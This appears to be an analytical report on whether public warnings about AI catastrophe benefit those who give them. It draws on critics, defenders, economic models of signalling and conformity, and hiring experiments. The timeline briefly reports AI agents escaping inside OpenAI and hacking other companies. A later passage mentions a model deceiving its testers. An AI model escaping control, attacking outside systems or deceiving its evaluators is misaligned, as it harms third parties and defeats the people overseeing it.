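# Does warning about AI catastrophe pay? Hiring, reputation, press and political incentives

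## The claim that warning about AI brings rewards

Several people leading the development of artificial intelligence (AI) say publicly that the technology could kill everyone, yet they continue to develop it. Some listeners take the warnings at face value. Others suspect that the speakers benefit from them, because a warning makes a product sound powerful, attracts staff and reporters, and gets governments to listen to the speaker. Those who defend the speakers answer that warnings do a company more harm than good, because they bring insults, frighten customers and make politicians hostile. Whether the warnings are true needs separate evidence from the speakers' motives, since people can warn of a real danger for selfish reasons or be wrong with nothing to gain.

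In this report, catastrophe concern means the stated view that advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity or permanently remove human control. People who hold this view often give a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. "Doomer" is a mostly pejorative name for someone who thinks that outcome likely. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models.

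### The statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, brought the puzzle to a wide public on 30 May 2023, when it released its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signers, including the chief executives of three frontier labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared a Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign. None of Meta's leaders had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's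 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Some signers had no obvious stake in AI, among them the climate writer Bill McKibben and a former president of Estonia.

The organisers placed a short preamble above the sentence, saying that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. They hoped a brief text would overcome this difficulty and show worried experts how many others shared their worry. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private, and that people wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers". Hinton had left Google that month, saying he wanted to speak more freely. This suggests that warning had some drawbacks for those who did it in 2023. But the organisers had an interest in presenting it that way, since a campaign gains if its signers look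 brave, and their preamble gives no measure of how large the drawbacks were.

### Four supposed rewards

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines the dispute between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who fear a future loss of control. It also lists the commercial advantages that critics attribute to talk of extinction. One is that such talk helps a company recruit by making its work sound important and prestigious. It may attract both ambitious engineers who want to build the most consequential technology in history and worried engineers who want an employer that shares their concern.

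Moral standing is another claimed reward. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, describes a pitch in which a company presents itself as a saviour, promising that its own AI will be safe while its competitors' products are dangerous. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the risk similarly becomes a justification for building AI. The usual reason given for continuing despite a fear of extinction is that if conscientious people hold back, worse people will get there first.

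Frightening claims about AI also attract press coverage. Ng calls fear an inexpensive way to get people talking about a person or a company. Bristow and colleagues add that the press profits too, because dramatic stories hold readers and many readers think pessimists are intelligent and optimists are naive. The attention can then bring in customers and investors. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it, and jokes that a machine able to end civilization can presumably handle your email. Serazio was writing while OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock-market listings.

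Critics call this effect criti-hype, meaning criticism that accepts and spreads a company's exaggerated claims about its product's power. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined the term, defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted by Seymour). The critic need not work for the company or even like it. Bristow and colleagues report a worry that well-meaning academics and campaigners unintentionally promote corporate interests whenever they discuss extinction. But calling a warning criti-hype assumes that the company's claims are exaggerated.

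The remaining reward is influence with governments. The usual charge is regulatory capture, in which the companies that a rule should restrain shape it to serve themselves. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, cites a wider definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. The paper also explains that AI is prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and lawmakers who know they don't understand it turn for advice to the firms they mean to regulate. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected risks of AI, points to an earlier stage, when somebody decides which problem the rules should address. That decision is itself political, and the industry takes part in it.

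Critics disagree about what captured rules would look like. Some say the leading companies want heavy rules because red tape hurts small rivals more. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs to keep what Doescher calls an effective oligopoly. Others say the companies want light rules and that talk of extinction serves as a distraction. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023 that action against a hypothetical threat would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would cost far less than repairing the bias, surveillance and job losses that AI already causes. Altman's conduct in 2023 gave some support to both views. He told a Senate panel that AI warranted government intervention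 and supported licences for makers of the largest models, as Roose reported, but he also warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if its rules became too burdensome, as Calo pointed out.

### What warning can cost

People who warn about AI catastrophe also lose in several ways, and only the balance of these gains and losses is relevant to their motives. This balance is their net private reward, which excludes any effect the warning has on the danger itself. A speaker whose net private reward is negative may still voice concern out of conviction.

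The most visible penalty for warning about AI is ridicule. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares AI safety researchers to imaginary drone experts who ignore collisions with passenger jets and draw large salaries for worrying that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes less playful attacks from September 2026, when social media users posted long threads "exposing" former lab employees who had warned about AI and tabloids ran stories that looked planted. Johnston attributes much of the campaign's reach to industry insiders and political groups, but concedes that many well-funded groups push the opposite message and deserve scepticism too.

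People who warn about AI can also lose their jobs or their standing at work. Bristow and colleagues report that some researchers who fear a loss of control over AI complain that colleagues and employers punish them for raising the concern in good faith. The same paper records an almost identical complaint from researchers who study bias and other present harms, so any penalty may fall on employees who raise awkward concerns of any kind. It is less clear whether companies lose customers. Jacobin concludes from the record that the warnings have not hurt business, though one would expect some buyers to avoid a product whose maker calls it potentially lethal.

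Warnings about AI met open political hostility in 2026, a poor result for any company that hoped they would win favourable rules. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump had largely dismissed worries about AI as fearmongering. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House "AI czar", told an interviewer "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also advised Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rather rely on product liability to discipline the companies than have officials approve their models.

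### Who is speaking

The balance differs from speaker to speaker. Executives usually own part of the company they run, so they can gain all four rewards, but they can also incur a president's displeasure. Lab employees own shares too, but they depend on their employer's goodwill, so it matters a great deal whether a warning agrees with the company's line. For example, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly supported him, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent, and kept his job. Seymour reads Hubinger's post as a statement the company had approved.

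Academics have no product to sell, but a frightening claim can bring them invitations and readers. Some also work in industry. David Silver, for example, signed the 2023 statement as a scientist at both Google DeepMind and University College London. Staff of safety nonprofits are paid by donors who think the danger is serious, which rewards alarm. Ng imagines a legislator who promises to protect voters from an extinction that callous colleagues ignore. A politician can also court voters and donors who find such talk absurd.

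### The case for suspicion and the reply

In his letter for the 2024 Halloween issue of his newsletter, Ng asks why people who know the field well express a fear of extinction that he considers unrealistic. Besides easy publicity and the chance to be seen as a saviour, he lists three direct incentives. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including developers who release their models openly. Some entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger to excite investors. Some people who press for regulation may profit from helping companies comply with it, and Ng thinks this kind of conflict of interest was behind SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California.

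Ng also says in the letter that he has watched people begin with mild remarks about danger, receive a little attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. After a few such steps, people feel bound to stay consistent with what they have already said, which psychologists call commitment and consistency bias, and all of this can happen without anyone lying. Ng cautions that the motives behind any particular person's actions are "hard to guess", so he prefers to debate policies on their merits. He also declares his own interest as a strong supporter of open-source AI.

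Other critics are more willing to accept that the warnings are sincere. Calo thinks that most signers of the 2023 statement, some of them friends and mentors, were genuinely worried, but he still concludes that "doomsaying is great marketing". Seymour does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger. Karpf (2026) argues in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the speakers believe what they say, but that outsiders have no duty to believe it too. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company himself, took the opposite view in September 2026, saying of the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI staff, "I think we should believe them" (quoted in Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). Legum himself looks at conduct instead of belief. He calls Amodei's proposed remedies relatively toothless and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is reining in its own development. Outright accusations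 of bad faith are rarer, but Sacks came close to one when he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

The fullest reply is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the essayist Scott Alexander (2026). He discusses three motives that commentators attribute to the labs: hype, distraction from present harms, and regulatory capture, which he calls the most popular explanation. He says all three explanations are "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

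- Experts outside the big companies worry just as much as those inside. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and then turns to people who left. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, though the refusal could have cost $2 million in shares. Coxon, too, probably gave up millions.
- The leaders who now give the warnings gave them before they had companies. Amodei, for one, was debating the danger in 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.
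- The supposed plots, if they were real, would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander and the milder critics are partly addressing different claims. Alexander disputes the claim that the warnings are a deliberate scheme, and his evidence about dates and departures is relevant to that. Calo and Serazio make the weaker claim that sincere warnings happen to serve the companies that employ the speakers. Ng's account of escalation is between the two, since it allows for an honest worry before any reward and a louder one afterward.

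### A short timeline

Before 2023, the people worried about AI catastrophe were mainly philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, some AI researchers, and effective altruists, who try to do the most good with the resources they have. But according to Jacobin, fear of extinction was already part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, few of them from the leading labs. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris, Hinton left Google, and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

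Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI, the argument over SB-1047 and Ng's letter all came in 2024 and 2025. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book became a bestseller, and its admirers included both Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon.

In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They also describe how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. Coxon resigned in early September. Amodei then published an essay urging the industry to slow down, Musk joined the call for safety, and Sacks dismissed the alarm as a political ploy. On 29 September Amodei and other AI executives met Trump at the White House. Within about two weeks Doescher, Serazio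 and Alexander had each published an explanation of why the executives were warning about AI.

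## What economic theory predicts about who speaks and who stays silent

Whether somebody warns about AI depends partly on what the warning brings them and partly on how worried they are. A very simple model puts the two together. Let R stand for a person's net private reward from speaking, and let C stand for the weight of their own concern, meaning how hard conviction pushes them to speak. The person speaks when

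R + C > 0.

C is large for someone who is seriously worried, because silence would trouble them and they hope a warning might reduce the danger. For someone who isn't worried, C is zero or slightly negative, since most people dislike saying things they don't believe.

Suppose C is 3 for a worried researcher and −1 for an unworried one. When R is zero, only the worried researcher speaks, and listeners can take every warning as sincere. If R rises to 2, C + R becomes 1 for the unworried researcher, so both speak and some warnings are insincere. If R falls to −4, C + R becomes −1 for the worried researcher, so nobody speaks, even though that researcher is as worried as before.

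R also changes with the audience. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, treat social approval as a subsidy on what people say and disapproval as a tax. They imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill in front of sceptical supervisors and then exaggerates it for reporters. An AI researcher could likewise have a positive R with a journalist and a negative one with a manager who has a product to launch.

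The model simplifies by treating concern (C) as fixed. If attention makes people more alarmist, as Ng believes, a reward can raise C later, and someone who started out exaggerating could end up sincere.

### What a listener can infer

People differ in both R and C, so a change in rewards alters the share of each group that speaks. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers are seriously concerned. All figures in this example are illustrative.

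| | Warning pays | Warning costs |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned researchers who speak | 240 of 300 (80%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Other researchers who speak | 140 of 700 (20%) | 14 of 700 (2%) |
| Chance that a speaker is concerned | 63% | 90% |
| Chance that a silent person is concerned | 10% | 21% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be applied here by counting people. When warning is rewarded, 380 people speak and 240 of them (63 percent) are concerned. When it is penalized, only 134 speak, but 120 of them (about 90 percent) are concerned. The concerned share of the silent group also rises, from 60 of 620 people (about 10 percent) to 180 of 866 (about 21 percent). A penalty therefore makes warnings more believable and silence less reassuring.

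The size of the reward for warning matters less to the listener than who responds to it. A large reward that only sincere people could receive would do the listener no harm. Concerned researchers are four times as likely as the others to speak when warning is rewarded, and twenty times as likely when it is penalized. Counting speakers is misleading in both cases, because 30 percent of researchers are concerned, but 38 percent speak when warning is rewarded and 13 percent when it is penalized.

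A listener often doesn't know which column applies. If both seem equally likely, the chance that a speaker is concerned is 70 percent. This is below the midpoint of 63 and 90 because warnings are more common where they are rewarded.

Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, argues that if everyone inflates their statements by the same amount, an experienced listener can adjust for it, as readers of recommendation letters do. This correction fails when some people distort much more than others and the listener can't tell who. If every AI expert added ten points to their p(doom), a listener could simply subtract ten. But if executives added ten while academics with cautious employers took off five, the listener would need to know a good deal about each speaker.

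### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when an action reveals something about the person who takes it. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and schooling doesn't change what anyone is worth. Education level y costs less productive workers y and more productive workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

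A less productive worker forgoes education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and a more productive worker acquires it if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1. Both conditions hold when the education threshold, y*, is between 1 and 2. At a threshold of 1.5, for instance, the less productive worker would keep only 0.5 after the cost of education and does better with the lower wage of 1, while the more productive worker keeps 1.25. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and employers could learn nothing about a worker's productivity from a diploma.

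A warning about AI signals sincerity if an insincere person would lose more than they gain by giving it, while a sincere person would still find it worthwhile. Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 meets this condition if an unworried scientist in his place would have preferred the job to the fame of leaving. The salary was worth the same to either scientist, so the difference has to come from what Spence calls psychic costs, in this case the distress a worried person feels at staying and keeping quiet. The same reasoning applies to shares that departing lab employees forfeit. Outsiders can't observe how much Hinton valued the job or the attention, so they can only judge whether an insincere person would have left. His departure could be a signal even if he didn't intend one, just as workers in Spence's model may go to school only because it raises their earnings.

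Spence distinguishes signals, which people can choose to alter, from indices such as age, which they can't. An old, dated statement works much like an index because no competitor can now acquire the same record. Amodei's arguments about AI danger in 2013 are an example. They are good evidence of what concerned him then, but weaker evidence of how worried he is today.

### Cheap talk

Most warnings require less sacrifice than a resignation. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Such talk can still inform the listener. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024) cover the two extremes. If speaker and listener want the same thing, the speaker can tell the whole truth and the listener can believe it. If their interests are directly opposed, the listener learns nothing from the talk.

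Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from his listeners' reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose an executive such as Altman has a private p(doom), that listeners initially regard every figure from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and that he wants them to act as if the danger were ten points higher than he believes. Listeners know this and discount any precise number, so he can convey at most one of two messages, "below 30" or "above 30". Listeners act as if the figure were 15 after the low message and 65 after the high one. If his true figure is exactly 30, he wants them to act on 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so he has no preference between the messages. Above 30 he prefers the high message and below 30 the low one, so listeners can believe both. If he wanted them to overshoot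 by 25 points or more, he could not credibly convey even this much.

In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book If Anyone Builds It, contrasts this with his 2023 address to Congress. By its account, he left that threat out and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and economic effects. Later that month he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. He gave up little by making any of these three statements, so the theory of cheap talk gives no reason to treat any one of them as his real opinion.

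Suspicion can also silence an honest adviser. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models a decision maker whose adviser may be honest or may always push for the same decision. The decision maker could be an official who, like Sacks, suspects that AI companies raise alarms to obtain favourable rules. In an example where danger and safety are equally likely at the outset and an honest adviser's evidence is right 90 percent of the time, a warning raises the probability of danger from 50 to 90 percent if the official is certain that the adviser is honest. It raises it only to 63 percent if the official thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased. A reassuring message lowers it to 10 percent in both cases, because a biased adviser would always warn.

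An adviser who expects to give more advice later now has a reason to hold back. Amodei, if he is sincere, might play down one danger so that the official will believe him about the next. Morris proves that if advisers care enough about their reputation, their messages stop carrying any information. The official's suspicion still has some use, since it also restrains dishonest advisers and can help expose them. If the official instead suspects the companies of hiding dangers, reassurance damages the adviser's reputation.

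### The mission discount

Executives who warn about AI are often also recruiting. Economists have measured a "mission discount" in several other industries, which is the pay workers give up to work for an employer whose purpose they value. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 engineers who share Amodei's fears would each accept $50,000 a year less at Anthropic than at a lab that ignored the danger. His warnings would then save the company $10 million a year, which would count towards his R whether or not he believed what he said.

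The saving depends on the engineers believing him. Dadon, Villeval and Zultan (2024), in *Corporate Social Responsibility as a Signal in the Labor Market*, model a similar problem with employers who give to charity. Public-spirited employers always donate and later help a worker in trouble. Selfish employers never help, but some donate to make low wages more attractive. If 30 percent of employers are public-spirited and 20 percent of the selfish ones donate, a donor is public-spirited with probability 68 percent. If all the selfish ones donate, that probability falls to 30 percent and workers learn nothing from the donation. By the same logic, concern about catastrophe would lose its value in recruitment once every lab voiced it. The theory did poorly in their laboratory experiment, where donors were no more likely than other employers to help a worker after a loss.

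### Following the crowd

Experts may also copy one another to protect their reputation for competence. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled two managers who decide in turn whether to invest. Neither knows whether they are talented, and talented managers tend to see the same evidence. If the second manager contradicts the first, employers suspect that both are less able, so the second may ignore their own information and copy the first. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that copying usually arises in this model even if talented managers' errors are unrelated. They also distinguished this reputational herding from statistical herding, in which people follow others because they think the others know something. Either kind could add names to a list of signatures, but people who sign to protect their reputation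 need not believe what they sign.

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) examines a single expert whom an evaluator will judge after the truth comes out. In its simplest version, the expert has evidence pointing to one of two outcomes and must predict one. Suppose the evidence points the right way 80 percent of the time and everyone starts by giving catastrophe a 10 percent chance. An expert who then sees alarming evidence should now believe the chance is 31 percent. Catastrophe is still the less likely outcome, so the expert looks best by predicting safety. The evaluator knows this and learns nothing from the prediction. In this example, experts report honestly only when the starting probability is between 20 and 80 percent.

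Lina Khan offers a possible case of such shading. In 2023, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she estimated the chance that AI would kill everyone. She said that she had to stay an optimist and would "hedge on the side of lower risk", then offered "Maybe, like, 15 percent", as *If Anyone Builds It* quotes her. Her wording fits an expert who moves a number towards what listeners expect, though she may have been unsure. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that such experts can credibly convey the direction of their information but not its strength. On that view, her audience could infer from Khan's answer that she took the danger seriously, but could learn little about whether her private estimate was nearer 10 or 30 percent.

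Concern for reputation can lead experts to exaggerate their views rather than moderate them. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that this happens when experts know how able they are and the evaluator takes their stated beliefs at face value, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs. An expert may therefore state a very high p(doom) to look well informed.

These models also assume that the evaluator sees the outcome, but after an extinction-level catastrophe there may be nobody left to credit whoever predicted it. A warner can lose standing if no catastrophe happens but gain little if one does, which favours giving low or vague probabilities. Forecasts of smaller events, such as whether AI agents will escape their makers' control in a given year, avoid this problem and let forecasters build a track record.

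### Saying what the room wants to hear

The economist Timur Kuran describes a more direct form of conformity, which he calls preference falsification and defines as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). Kuran and Sunstein use the term knowledge falsification for misreporting what one thinks is true. A researcher who hides a high p(doom) is falsifying knowledge, but social pressure works the same way in both cases.

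Kuran divides a speaker's satisfaction into three parts: getting the outcome they want, being true to themselves, and pleasing others. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, gives the example of someone who prefers 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 but would please others most by declaring 70. They would say 30 if they cared little about reputation and 70 if they cared about nothing else, though most people land somewhere between. Each person also has a threshold of public support at which they switch sides.

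Public opinion can look stable and then shift suddenly when people wait for a certain number of others to speak first. Suppose a frontier lab has ten worried employees. The first will speak whatever happens, the second once one colleague has spoken, the third after two, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the first employee were slightly more cautious and also waited for one colleague, nobody would speak, even though the group's private opinions would be almost identical. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including those who took part. A statement that publishes hundreds of names at once avoids this problem because nobody has to go first.

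Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Hubinger's public support for him fit this pattern, though they don't prove it. Coxon's example may have moved Hubinger past his threshold for speaking out. But if Seymour is right that the company approved Hubinger's post, Hubinger faced no penalty for it.

The pressure can also favour alarm. Kuran and Sunstein note that some people welcome public disapproval when a dissenting community admires them for it, and that they avoid challenging that community's norms. At a lab or nonprofit where most colleagues fear catastrophe, "doomer" may be a compliment and an unworried employee may keep quiet. How harsh the pressure becomes depends partly on who benefits from applying it. *Cancel Culture and Social Learning* (Marinovic, Cianciaruso and Guttman, 2022) presents a model in which attacks on dissenters, and the resulting self-censorship, arise only if some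 listeners may gain directly from attacking. The industry insiders and political groups Johnston describes might gain in this way.

### When selection looks like an incentive

People choose their employers, and this can produce the pattern that critics attribute to rewards. Suppose a lab known for its warnings hires 100 of the 1,000 researchers in the earlier example, 300 of whom are concerned. Sixty of the recruits come from the concerned group because they like the lab's purpose, and forty come from the other 700. A survey would then find that 60 percent of the lab's employees are concerned, compared with 27 percent of the remaining researchers, even though the job has changed nobody's opinion and no one has said anything insincere.

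Selection can also hide an incentive. If the most frightened employees resign or never join, a lab may look calm even while it rewards everyone who sounds alarmed. A comparison between groups can't separate selection from incentives. Records of what the same people said before, during and after their employment would be much more informative. Concern that began years before the job points to selection, while concern that appeared with the job and faded after it points to an incentive.

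### Five predictions

If rewards drive expressed concern, the following patterns should appear.

1. Concern should be weaker among people who can't collect the rewards. A chief executive with shares has more to gain from a warning than a retired professor does. Equal concern in both groups would count against the incentive explanation. A gap would support it only if selection could not account for the difference.

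2. Concern should begin when the rewards appear. If Anyone Builds It recalls that the book's authors advised Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI, and advised Amodei against scaling up AI before he joined it. That advice came too early for the labs' profits to explain it, though later rewards could have made such warnings louder, and the small movement of those years had its own donors and admirers to please.

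3. Concern should be stronger in public than in anonymous answers. If penalties dominate, the gap should run the other way, which makes this an unusually clean test. Braghieri asked Californian students about sensitive political topics, promising some of them anonymity and hinting to others that fellow students might see their answers with their names. The second group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view that students considered acceptable on campus, and carried 25 to 50 percent less information about the students' characteristics and behaviour. Anonymity has a drawback that The New Republic's *Private Truths, Public Lies* notes of secret ballots: it is sometimes useful to hold people's judgments up to scrutiny.

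4. Concern should fall when critics punish it. Sincere people also fall silent under a penalty, so a drop in the number of warnings proves little by itself. In the example of the 1,000 researchers, the number of concerned speakers halves when warning begins to cost, while the number of unconcerned speakers falls by nine tenths. It therefore matters a great deal who stopped.

5. Concern should come with policy demands that favour the speaker. A company seeking an advantage would ask for rules that it can meet and its rivals can't. But a sincere founder may also prefer such rules, having built the company around methods that they consider safest. A demand that would hurt the speaker more than competitors is harder to explain by self-interest.

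Each pattern has at least one innocent explanation, so finding only one is weak evidence for the incentive account. The case would be stronger if several appeared in the same group of speakers.

### Motive and truth

Some people object that these incentives are irrelevant. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that whether the danger is real doesn't depend on whether executives profit from talking about it, and that people should examine the technology instead. This is plainly correct as a claim about the danger.

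But a listener who can't assess the technology has to rely partly on what experts say, so the experts' motives matter. Suppose that half of all experts would be seriously concerned if the danger were real, and a fifth would be if it were not. A listener who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the danger is real then hears a warning from one expert, picked at random. If experts always said what they thought, the listener should raise that estimate to 71 percent. With the speaking rates from the earlier example, the listener should raise it to 69 percent if warning is penalized and 61 percent if it is rewarded. The estimate should stay at 50 percent only if unconcerned experts warn as readily as concerned ones. With these illustrative numbers, the reward roughly halves the warning's effect but never makes the warning evidence of safety.

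Several warnings provide less evidence than this calculation suggests if the speakers have been copying one another. For example, if 300 people sign a statement and many of them signed because others had, their signatures represent fewer than 300 independent judgments.

Listeners sometimes treat an interested speaker's statement as evidence for the opposite. Kuran and Sunstein discuss Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State notorious for buried chemical waste, and suppose that a chemical industry spokesperson releases data showing little danger there. Most people would discount the data, and some would suspect a cover-up and become more afraid. Applying this reasoning to AI companies' warnings requires showing that the companies benefit from them overall. The chemical industry had an obvious interest in making the contamination look trivial, but calling its own product lethal can hurt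 an AI company as well as help it.

Arguments that a listener can check differ from testimony. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) separates models of cheap talk from models of verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie about it. If a company publishes an experiment in which its model deceives the people testing it, along with everything needed to repeat the work, an outside team can find out whether the result holds, whatever the company hopes for its share price. Those hopes may still have influenced which experiments the company published, so a reader who has checked one result has reason to ask about the unpublished ones and to seek out researchers with different interests.

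## Experiments on how workers and audiences respond

In theory, a warning could bring a company cheaper staff or a more attentive audience. Experiments can measure how large these rewards are, which theory alone can't do. When researchers decide at random who sees a message, the people who see it should otherwise resemble those who don't, so selection can't explain a difference in how they respond. Economists have run several such experiments on whether a stated social purpose attracts workers, though the purposes were charitable or environmental and none of the employers was an AI company. Experiments on audiences have used warnings about AI.

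### Purpose as a recruiting tool

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up their own data-entry company and used the same advertisement to recruit workers in twelve American cities in the autumn of 2016. The 1,103 people who replied each received one of four letters at random, offering either $11 or $15 an hour. At each wage, one version of the letter added four sentences explaining that some of the company's clients were charities, such as ones that help underprivileged children get an education, and that it charged them only what the work cost. The table gives the share of each group that applied.

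| | Ordinary letter | Letter with social purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $11 an hour | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 an hour | 40.8% | 49.4% |

On average, the four sentences raised the application rate by 8.4 percentage points, or about 24 percent. The extra $4 an hour, a 36 percent rise in pay, raised it by 11 points, or about 32 percent. The paper's abstract describes the two effects as comparable, but by its figures the effect of the purpose was about three quarters as large as that of the pay rise. Each comparison had roughly 550 people per side, so chance alone could shift each estimate by about six points in either direction, and the experiment can't establish which effect was larger. The $11 letter with a purpose drew almost as many applicants as the $15 letter without one, a saving of nearly $4 an hour that is consistent with the idea of a mission discount.

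The purpose also changed who applied. Hedblom and colleagues hired 170 randomly chosen applicants to record details such as potholes and broken windows in street photographs. They estimated that those recruited with the charitable letter needed about 15 percent less time per photograph, after allowing for the reminders about charity work shown to all employees on alternate days. A company with an attractive purpose may therefore gain better workers as well as more of them.

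Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, measured how much pay workers in two online labour markets would give up to work for a socially responsible employer, which job applications don't directly show. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small payments, Burbano posed as a company and offered a one-minute job interpreting an image. Of the 434 workers in the final sample, 342 read one of four messages about the company's gifts to charity, and 92 read no such message. All of them then marked which payments between zero and 30 cents they would accept. Burbano drew a payment at random and gave the job only to workers who had agreed to that amount, so anyone who overstated the lowest payment they would accept risked losing work they wanted.

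Workers who had read about the charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, 11 percent less than the 15.8 cents the others asked for, but the difference was only marginally significant. The effect was much clearer among workers with a perfect approval rating from past employers. Without a message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium. However, the estimate of the premium is based on few people, because the comparison group was small and under a third of those in it who gave a rating reported a perfect one.

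The other market was Elance, a site for freelancers, where Burbano worked with a real start-up that wanted a list of websites typed into a spreadsheet. Half of the 79 bidders, chosen at random, read that the company aimed to have a positive effect on the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, 44 percent less than the $131 average from the others. A few very high bids in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrank to about $30 after Burbano left out the most extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the bidders. The message also promised excellent service to customers, and Burbano concedes that the design can't separate the effect of that promise from that of the social purpose.

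A larger study from Brazil tested people looking for ordinary jobs. In *Polarizing Corporations*, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2024) worked with Catho, the country's largest job platform, and asked 1,206 of its users to rate 20 invented job postings each on a seven-point scale. The users knew the postings were invented but had a reason to answer honestly, because Catho would use their ratings to recommend real vacancies. Some postings described the employer's environmental, social or governance (ESG) practices or displayed a certificate for them. The others had a filler sentence of about the same length instead, and the researchers varied pay and benefits independently.

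An ESG statement or certificate raised interest by about a tenth of a point. Higher pay also raised interest only slightly, so the statement or certificate had the same effect, on average, as an extra 426 reais a month, or about 10 percent of the average respondent's wage. Nearly all of the effect came from respondents who had a university degree, were white, or described themselves as liberal or moderate. Colonnelli and colleagues estimate that graduates valued ESG at roughly 15 percent of pay and people without a degree at about 1 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero.

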